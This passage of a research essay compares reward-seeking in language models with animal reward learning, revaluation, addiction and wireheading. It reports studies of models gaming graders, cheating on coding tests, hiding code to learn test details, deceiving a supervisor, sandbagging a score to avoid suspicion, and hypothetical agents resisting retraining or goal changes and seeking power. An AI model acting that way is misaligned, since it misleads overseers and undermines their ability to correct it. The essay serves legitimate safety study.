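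A model may learn to break rules it was trained to follow if breaking them is later rewarded. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a model to follow principles that included never gaming an evaluation. The model still learned to cheat on coding tasks when later reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

### How close is this to revaluation in rats?

Both kinds of experiment change something after training and then check whether behavior changes too. In both, a purely habitual agent should carry on as before. The experimenters who made rats thirsty or ill changed how much a drink was worth to them, but not what they had learned about how to get it. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what a model believed would earn the grader's approval, without changing how much that approval was worth. This is more like telling a rat that the food now comes from the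 other lever.

The model also had to learn the new belief by training to predict thousands of documents, which changed its weights. So the result shows that a model's behavior can change without any reward for the new behavior, but not that it can change without learning. The rats likewise learned, without any reward for approaching the lever, that it predicted salt, but the state of their bodies turned their avoidance into attraction.

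The models seem closer to Dickinson and Dawson's thirsty rats, which combined a learned liking for sugar water with what they knew about the lever. If reinforcement learning taught o3 to value the grader's approval, the documents only had to describe a new way to get it. Past reinforcement and belief would then both be necessary. Shard theory can explain this result without an innate circuit, but the explanation would require a shard focused on the grader, which Turner did not expect to become an agent's main concern.

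When Højmark and colleagues put the preferences in the prompt instead of using finetuning, both the earliest and the latest o3 checkpoints sided with the grader. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users was 56 points for the early checkpoint and 69 for the late one. But the gap between the grader and OpenAI's leadership was 50 and 48 points, and other placements in the prompt gave larger gaps for the early checkpoint. The researchers trust these comparisons less than the ones based on finetuning, because a model that recognizes such a prompt as a test may respond to what it thinks the testers want. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which could have reduced its gaps. Still, these results show that a model can act on what it has just read about a grader without any change to its weights.

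*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test, in which o3 receives an instruction to give one kind of number and a hint in the prompt that a different kind earns reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the o3 that OpenAI released. It also followed the hint when "reward" was replaced with "score" or "grade", but not when it was replaced with "cost" or "loss".

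Changing the label resembles revaluation more closely than the document experiments do, because it reverses whether the number is worth having. A model that had only learned to obey hints would have followed both kinds of hint. But the model knew from ordinary text that people try to raise scores and lower costs, so the result does not show a motive that arose without learning.

A fuller test would make the grader's approval worthless to a model and see which behaviors stopped. Anthropic has done something similar by intervening on a model's internal activity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account for OpenAI's blog, mentions Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its training environment for reward, and that this could affect its behavior. When Anthropic's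 researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behavior changed, mostly in style and presentation, and it earned less reward in training. So some of the model's behavior depended on its representation of a grader, but much of it apparently did not.

### Specification gaming and reward optimization

Turner's December 2025 essay, which predates these results, classed nearly all the cheating that people had observed in models as specification gaming, not reward optimization. Reward optimization means trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by changing the code that calculates the reward or by searching for whatever input the grader scores highest. Turner blames confusion between the two on the term "reward hacking", which people have used for both.

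Newer cases mostly look like specification gaming too. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests it would face. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. But the model could have sought this information without caring about the reward signal itself.

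It can be hard to distinguish tampering with the reward mechanism from falsifying the evidence it uses. Suppose an engineer asks a model to make a program faster, and the model rewrites the timer so that it always shows zero seconds. This is reward tampering if the timer counts as part of the reward mechanism. If the timer counts as an instrument that the mechanism reads, the model has only falsified the evidence. The model may not distinguish between the two.

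Turner's main evidence that models don't tamper with their reward was a 2024 Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. It trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating, to see whether the model would go on to modify its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This counts against a strong natural tendency to tamper in that model, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable and have had much more reinforcement learning.

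The same essay withdraws one of Turner's earlier arguments. In 2022 Turner reasoned that reward-seeking would have to appear early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent would not yet know about reward then. This seems to fit people, who care about friends long before they hear of dopamine, but a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore have thoughts about reward from the start, and by Turner's account, reinforcement can strengthen them.

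The REINFORCE rule from earlier shows how much this matters. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in a fraction p of its attempts, and that attempts of this kind earn an average reward of 0.8 while the others earn 0.6. If we treat thinking about the grader as one of two actions, the average change in its preference per attempt is

η × p × (1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.6)

With η = 1 and p = 0.0001, this comes to about 0.00002. With p = 0.1, it is 0.018, about 900 times as much. If p is 0, it is 0, however useful the thought would be. For the o3 checkpoints, p was well above 0. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, both the early and the late checkpoint reasoned openly about a grader in roughly 30 percent of attempts.

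Turner gives two further reasons for considering reward optimization more likely than in 2022. Models have been trained on many stories in which clever AI systems pursue reward, and might imitate them. It also seems easier than Turner had expected to give a model almost any priority, including reward, by instructing it or training it on examples. Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce the goal on its own, and neither reason requires it to.

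### Does the 2026 result meet Turner's forecasts?

Turner turned the prediction into two forecasts with explicit criteria. The first comes true if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication describes a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions. First, when given a clear choice between getting more reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting more reward, the system must choose more reward in over 70 percent of cases, across a variety of tasks. Second, this preference must come from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or examples that teach the system to maximize reward. Third, the system must try to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

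The 2026 study comes closest to identifying the origin of the behavior. OpenAI's training run was meant to improve the model's abilities, and the model became more sensitive to the grader as training went on. The documents changed what the model believed about the grader but contained no instruction to obey it.

The study does not establish the required preference. In the tests of programming style, either style completes the task. One version of the promise test does present a choice like Turner's, because the grader rewarded honesty while OpenAI's leadership wanted the program finished. The late checkpoint broke its promise only 9 percent of the time, so it usually gave up the task and did what it believed would earn reward. But people also want models to keep promises, and this was one kind of situation. Across the tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints chose the action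 aimed at the grader in only about 40 percent of attempts.

The late checkpoint clearly does not meet the requirement to influence the reward signal. It deceived a supervisor to finish a program, but it did not alter its score or deceive the grader. Højmark and colleagues also mention a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview that comes closer to meeting it. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, and it submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. That was an attempt to mislead whoever checked the result, but a single episode does not show a reliable preference.

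Unlike the first forecast, the second also requires researchers to rule out that the system was imitating text about misbehaving AI from its training data. They could do this by reproducing the result in a model trained on no text about AI, by removing the stereotype of misbehaving AI from the model, or by showing in some other way that reinforcement learning alone was responsible. Nobody has tested the o3 result in any of these ways.

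Neither forecast has come true on this evidence. But the criteria are so demanding that a model could meet neither and still be far from what Turner's essay led readers to expect. A model that breaks promises whenever it believes the grader would approve is pursuing a high score, even if it would never tamper with the code that records the score. In ordinary use there is often no such code to tamper with, so the difference between a model that would tamper and one that wouldn't might never become visible.

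### Reward for its own sake, or for something else?

A model might seek its grader's approval as an end in itself, which Højmark and colleagues call terminal reward-seeking. Or it might seek approval as a means to something else, which is instrumental reward-seeking. For example, a model that wanted to keep its present goals might try to score well so that its developers would have no reason to retrain it. The study's measurement doesn't distinguish the two kinds of reward-seeking, because in both cases the model does what it believes the grader rewards.

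Only a terminal reward-seeker values reward in the sense that Turner argued against. An instrumental reward-seeker has some other goal, as Turner predicted, although that goal could be more dangerous.

The o3 checkpoints have been hard to classify. In the discussion below *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers behind the experiments says that people often find the late checkpoint less worrying because they think it only wants reward on its current task. The researcher's own view is "we can't tell what it is". Asking the model about its motives doesn't help, because questions that touch on reward lead to long chains of thought about what the questioner wants, and these support almost any interpretation.

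A commenter disagrees, arguing that a model protecting a hidden goal would not take obvious bait and reveal that it ignores instructions, as the late checkpoint did. The researcher answers that the model risked little by doing so, because developers don't usually respond to this sort of misbehavior with retraining deep enough to remove a hidden goal, and a model might know that.

The researcher also suggests that a model could start seeking reward as a means to another goal. Because this works so well in training, reinforcement could then turn it into something like a habit, so that the model seeks reward without thinking about that goal. Given this model's limited abilities, the researcher doubts that it was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, but thinks that more capable models might.

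Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that instead of reward itself, a model might care about how strongly training reinforces each of its actions, or about being deployed. These goals would usually lead to the same behavior in training, so a test that finds sensitivity to the grader can't distinguish between them.

Revaluation suggests a way to study this question. If a model seeks approval only to avoid retraining, approval should lose its value once the model believes that no score can affect its future, just as food loses its value to a rat that is full.

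| What drives the behavior | New belief about what the grader rewards | Belief that the grader's scores can't affect the model's future |
|---|---|---|
| A habit built by past rewards | Behavior stays the same | Behavior stays the same |
| Reward for its own sake | Behavior follows the grader | Behavior still follows the grader |
| Reward as a way to avoid retraining | Behavior follows the grader | Behavior stops following the grader |

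Højmark and colleagues tested the first kind of belief. Their method could in principle also instill the second kind, by finetuning one copy of a model on documents in which its training has ended for good and another on documents in which its training continues. The result would be clear only if reward-seeking had not already become a habit, because a model with that habit might keep trying to please the grader even if it believed its training had ended.

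## Does the split make wireheading more or less likely?

Wireheading is named after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current through a wire in their brains. Some kept pressing until they collapsed from exhaustion. These rats, like drug addicts, can look like proof that a mind trained by reward will pursue the reward signal once it can.

But this comparison mixes up wireheading with two other things. Wireheading is wanting the reward signal itself. Someone who knows about the brain might want that signal and accept any pill or wire that produced it. A drug or an electrode can also make an animal want something else more strongly, even if the animal has no idea that a reward signal exists. And an agent might tamper with the mechanism that produces its reward for some other purpose, as an alcoholic does by taking disulfiram to stay sober.

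### What does a rat want when it presses for dopamine?

When a reward is better than expected, a rat's dopamine neurons fire about 10 to 20 times a second for roughly half a second. Experimenters who let animals stimulate these neurons usually use much faster pulses. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice quickly learned to press a lever for five seconds of stimulation at 50 pulses a second, and they showed no sign of becoming sated.

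*Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation* (Millard, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rats would also work for a more natural signal. Six rats received one-second bursts at 20 pulses a second, and five received bursts at 50. All the rats learned that one sound came with sugar pellets and another with stimulation, and then that one lever earned pellets and another stimulation. At first each press earned a reward, but later a reward took an average of five presses, and then ten.

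Both groups pressed for stimulation when every press delivered it. When each stimulation required more presses, the rats in the 20-pulse group largely stopped working for it, though they kept working for food pellets. The 50-pulse group worked about as hard for stimulation as for food.

The researchers then played the sounds while neither lever delivered anything. In both groups, the sound for pellets made the rats press the pellet lever more. The sound for stimulation made the rats press the stimulation lever more in the 50-pulse group, but not in the 20-pulse group. The 50-pulse rats treated the stimulation like a particular kind of food. If dopamine had given its sound a general value, they should have pressed both levers more.

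The slower bursts still worked as a teaching signal. In nine other rats, Millard and colleagues used them to overcome Kamin's blocking effect, much as Steinberg and colleagues had done, so that the rats learned about a redundant sound. The rats responded less to the sound after the researchers paired the food it predicted with illness, which shows that they had also learned which food to expect.

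A burst of roughly natural strength therefore taught the rats without giving them much reason to work for it, as we would expect on Turner's view. But the 20-pulse burst may have been too small a reward to keep them pressing. In three other rats, a food pellet released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens than the burst did, and for longer. Researchers could test this explanation by seeing whether rats will press ten times for a piece of food so small that it releases no more dopamine than the burst.

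Even rats that work hard for stimulation may not be after dopamine itself. In *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, rats that received a sensory cue with each burst of stimulation made many more unnecessary nose pokes than rats that received only the stimulation. This makes sense if dopamine works partly by making nearby cues attractive. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage in the final common* concludes that brain stimulation can be rewarding without acting through dopamine neurons, so the rats in the early electrode experiments may not have been working for dopamine.

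### What addiction shows

Terry Robinson and Berridge have argued since 1993 that addictive drugs, taken repeatedly with breaks in between, make the dopamine system of vulnerable people react more strongly to drugs and their cues. They call this incentive sensitization. It can last for years, and it increases "wanting" without increasing "liking". *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* cites a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol problem reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady.

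In another study in that review, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said that both buttons delivered a placebo, and often insisted that they were pressing both equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. They reported no pleasant feeling, so they can't have been pursuing one. This result fits well with Turner's account of reinforcement, in which a reward can make an action more likely without the person ever having the reward in mind.

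Some drugs for Parkinson's disease act directly on dopamine receptors, and up to 45 percent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop, binge on food or seek out sex. If these patients were pursuing dopamine activity itself, they would have little reason to go to a casino, because the medicine already provides it. This isn't decisive, since gambling may cause bursts of dopamine activity that a pill doesn't. Some patients take far more than their prescribed dose of L-dopa, another Parkinson's drug, but they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

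In the most extreme case, rats kept returning to touch a rod that gave them mild electric shocks, and even climbed over a barrier to reach it. Each time a rat touched the rod, researchers used a laser to stimulate part of its amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Robinson and Berridge describe this behavior as "wanting" something that brings no pleasure. But the rats may have returned for the stimulation rather than the rod. Testing them with the laser off would help to distinguish these explanations.

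Learning alone might also explain part of addiction. Suppose a drug produces a dopamine signal that the brain can't cancel by predicting it, so the error δ stays at 1 with every dose. With a learning rate of 0.1, the drug's learned value rises by 0.1 each time and reaches 3 after 30 doses, whereas the learned value of an ordinary reward of 1 approaches 1. In Zhang and colleagues' κ model, the drug's pull could also reach 3 if its learned value stayed at 1 and sensitization tripled κ. An addict would feel the same pull in both cases, but it would exceed the drug's learned value only in the second.

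Two findings count against the learning explanation. Millard and colleagues cite evidence that the brain learns to predict high-frequency dopamine stimulation, as it does other rewards, so the prediction error probably doesn't stay at 1 forever. Stress or excitement can also strengthen an addict's urges within moments, which a cached value can't explain unless the addict has learned a separate value for each state.

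Incentive sensitization is still disputed, especially for heroin and other opioids. Two brain-imaging studies found no dopamine release after an opioid dose in long-term users on methadone. Terry Robinson and Berridge (2026) reply in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* that methadone and recent drug use could have hidden the effect. In another study they cite, morphine changed the scanner's measure of dopamine by 8 to 9 percent in former users who were not dependent, which they estimate could reflect a fivefold increase in release.

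*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* objects that how much we want something normally follows how rewarding it is, and that the two diverge mainly when drugs or experimenters interfere with dopamine. If so, we can learn more from addiction about how motivation can break down than about how it usually works.

On balance, addiction looks more like motivation becoming detached from pleasure and judgment than like reward becoming the goal. Most addicts want a particular drug or activity, and some want it while wishing they didn't. The separation of wanting from learning helps explain this danger, which is different from wireheading.

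### Would an agent protect its present values?

Turner expects capable agents to avoid wireheading mainly because it would change what they care about. The trash robot would stay away from its reward button because it predicts that it would stop picking up trash once it started pressing the button. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. For example, someone who cares about dogs doesn't want to become a person who cares only about a wire.

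*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives a similar example. A man partway through a long campaign to prevent nuclear war would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because his campaign would then fail. Byrnes thinks agents that care about the distant future have a strong tendency to resist changes to their desires, but don't always do so, since people often welcome such changes as they grow older.

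The argument assumes that an agent's present values control its choice when the button is within reach, but addiction shows that they may not. Robinson and Berridge describe addiction as a compulsion that people can resist many times but may not resist every time. One lapse may be enough to start a binge. If someone has an independent 99 percent chance of resisting each temptation, their chance of resisting 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

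Staying away from the temptation works better. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight and begin to crave a cigarette as landing approaches. This suggests that people can best protect their values by planning at a distance, before a cue triggers "wanting". It also fits the experiments in which a change in an animal's body affected its actions near a reward more than its actions further away.

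The salt experiment reveals another gap in Turner's argument. An agent can avoid cigarettes because it expects the experience of smoking to change its desires. But the salt-starved rats acquired a new want without any such experience, so avoiding the lever would not have prevented the want. An agent whose wants can change this way would have to protect its internal state as well as choose its experiences carefully.

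An artificial agent need not have a separate process like cue-triggered "wanting", so it might protect its values more reliably than a person does, but this would not necessarily make it safer. Pope points out that the trash robot would probably want to control its reward button, if only to stop people from using the button to change its values. The robot could then resist its designers even though it had no interest in reward.

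### How strong would a wireheading drive be?

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* distinguishes two degrees of desire for the reward signal. An agent with a weak wireheading drive wants more reward, all else being equal, while an agent with a strong drive cares about nothing else. If we treat the wish to feel good as a rough human equivalent, nearly everyone has the weak drive and almost no one has the strong one. Byrnes names three factors that affect how much credit for a reward goes to the idea of the reward signal: timing, whether something else already predicts the reward, and built-in learning biases.

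If credit goes mainly to whatever comes just before a reward prediction error, the reward signal arrives too late to get much of it. Brain evidence supports this, since dopamine strengthens connections that were active just before it arrived. But thoughts about reward can still get credit if they come before the action, as they do when a language model reasons about its grader before answering.

Byrnes calls the effect of existing predictors "Finders Keepers". A child learns that candy is good long before learning that candy causes certain signals in the brain. By then the idea of candy already predicts the reward, so there is no error left to make the idea of the signals attractive. This is Kamin's blocking effect applied to thoughts. We can work it out by supposing that the predictions from two ideas add up, and that each error changes both ideas equally:

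| What the agent has already learned | Reward | First error | Final value of "candy" | Final value of "reward signal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy predicts a reward of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Candy predicts a reward of 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the first row, blocking protects the agent completely. In the second, the agent knows about both candy and the reward signal from the start, so the two share the credit. In the third, something such as an electrode has raised the reward above what candy predicts, so the idea of the signal gains value. This can happen in rats, which learned about a redundant sound when Millard and colleagues stimulated their dopamine neurons. Blocking therefore protects an agent that has never tried wireheading much better than one that has.

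Blocking limits what an agent comes to value through prediction errors, but the salt-starved rats wanted the lever without any new prediction error. In principle, an agent could come to want its reward signal in the same way. It would need an innate circuit for that signal, like the one the rats probably have for salt, and it is hard to see why one would have evolved. So in animals, wants that arise without reinforcement seem to make wireheading less likely, because they are directed at things the body needs.

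The remaining factor is that the brain may assign credit more readily to simple sensory patterns than to abstract ideas, though Byrnes is unsure how this works. Such a bias would fit the way cues can become attractive in themselves, as when drug users search the floor for pebbles that look like pieces of a drug. But vivid thoughts of taking a drug can also trigger "wanting", so the bias can't be absolute. There is no obvious reason to expect the same bias in a language model, which learns about both graders and trash by reading text.

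Byrnes expects a weak wireheading drive to be much more likely than a strong one, because a strong one would develop only if the reward signal received all the credit. Even a weak drive could matter in a capable agent. If the agent found an easy way to produce its own reward, it might expect people to try to stop it, which would give it a reason to prevent them.

### Fitting desires too closely or too loosely

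*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* presents wireheading as one result of training an agent's desires to fit the reward function too closely, including its mistakes. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, the agent may discover that it can force people to approve by kidnapping their families. Wireheading is the special case in which the mistake lies in how the system produces or records the reward.

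An engineer could try to prevent this by switching off the updates to the agent's desires while those desires still look good. But Byrnes doubts that good desires will necessarily come first. Suppose an engineer wants an agent to avoid misleading people. The reward function can punish only the deceptions that someone notices, so the agent may learn to avoid getting caught before it learns anything about honesty. Switching off the updates at that point would preserve the desire to avoid getting caught.

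Stopping early causes other problems too. The agent's desires may depend on accidents such as the order of its training tasks, which makes them hard to predict. They may also fail to carry over to new situations. People can consult their own moral feelings about whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, but an agent might have learned only a loose group of associations with the phrase, and new technology could separate things that used to go together. One commenter replies that language models such as Claude already reason fairly well about unfamiliar moral questions, using intuitions learned from text and later training. Byrnes answers a similar objection by noting that the internet is full of science fiction, so these questions may be less unfamiliar than they seem.

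Reward-driven training can be dangerous even if the agent never comes to want reward. Suppose an agent sometimes breaks a rule to get something it wants, and nobody notices. The reward function scores these cases as successes, and the agent gradually learns that breaking rules is fine when no one is watching. In Byrnes's example, it eventually copies itself onto the internet and begins to gather money and power. Past reinforcement built this motive, as Turner describes, and the agent never had to think about its reward signal.

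Byrnes thinks people avoid wireheading partly because the brain stops some of its learning at the right times. In his account, we learn compassion when other people are physically present. When they are absent, the circuit that recognizes others keeps responding to the thought of them but stops updating. Otherwise we might learn that harming distant people has no consequences for us. This hypothesis about the brain is not established, but if it is right, keeping some motives separate from ongoing learning helps prevent the brain from fitting its desires too closely to its rewards.

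### Wants that switch off

Beren Millidge, who helped develop the *Reward Bases* model, sees another advantage in how the brain controls motivation. His *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* points out that animals usually try to get enough of something, not as much as possible. A hungry animal looks for food, eats and then loses interest. Millidge proposes building artificial agents with similar control loops, which would raise or lower the weight on each goal as circumstances changed. Because the weights could change without retraining, engineers could also correct a badly chosen goal or make an agent more cautious while it was running.

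Suppose a robot needs ten batteries, and the weight it gives to finding another equals the fraction of the ten it still lacks. With four batteries the weight is 0.6, with nine it is 0.1, and with ten it is 0, so the robot turns to something else. A robot that maximized its number of batteries would never stop collecting them.

But a robot that plans ahead may still try to protect the ten it has with locks, guards and a hidden store of spares. A commenter on *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* cites formal work showing that agents which seek only a good enough outcome can still tend to seek power, but doubts that those particular arguments apply to real systems of this kind. Another problem is that blending two goals doesn't always produce sensible behavior. A driver who gives equal weight to turning left and right should choose one, not average them and drive straight ahead.

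The brain's control loops also fail in ways relevant to wireheading. People born without leptin, a hormone that signals how much fat the body has stored, crave food constantly even when they are obese. Their desire for food is otherwise mostly normal, but they lack the signal that should reduce it. The mice that never tired of dopamine stimulation show that a loop can also fail when something bypasses the need it monitors. Millidge describes the loops as only partly successful at preventing wireheading, and suspects that many people would remove theirs if they could, so that they could enjoy pleasure without it fading.

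Byrnes wants the supervisors of an AI system to be able to change its goals as quickly as a driver turns a steering wheel, but anyone else who gained access to the weights could change those goals too. In the salt experiment, an overnight course of injections was enough to make rats pursue something that had disgusted them. Doctors gave Parkinson's patients new urges without intending to. A language model can be easier to redirect, since an instruction in its prompt may be enough to change whose preferences it follows.

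The agent itself might also try to take control of the weights. One commenter on Millidge's proposal objects that adjustable goals help people only while people remain in control of the agent. If Turner is right that agents protect their present values, an agent that cared strongly about one goal would have a reason to stop anyone from reducing that goal's weight. Byrnes notes that people accept some changes to what they want and resist others. A person who likes chocolate ice cream may not mind preferring strawberry one day, but would object to gradually losing their love for their children. Byrnes hopes engineers can build an agent that wants its supervisors to keep adjusting its goals, but suspects they would need tools to find that idea among the agent's learned concepts.
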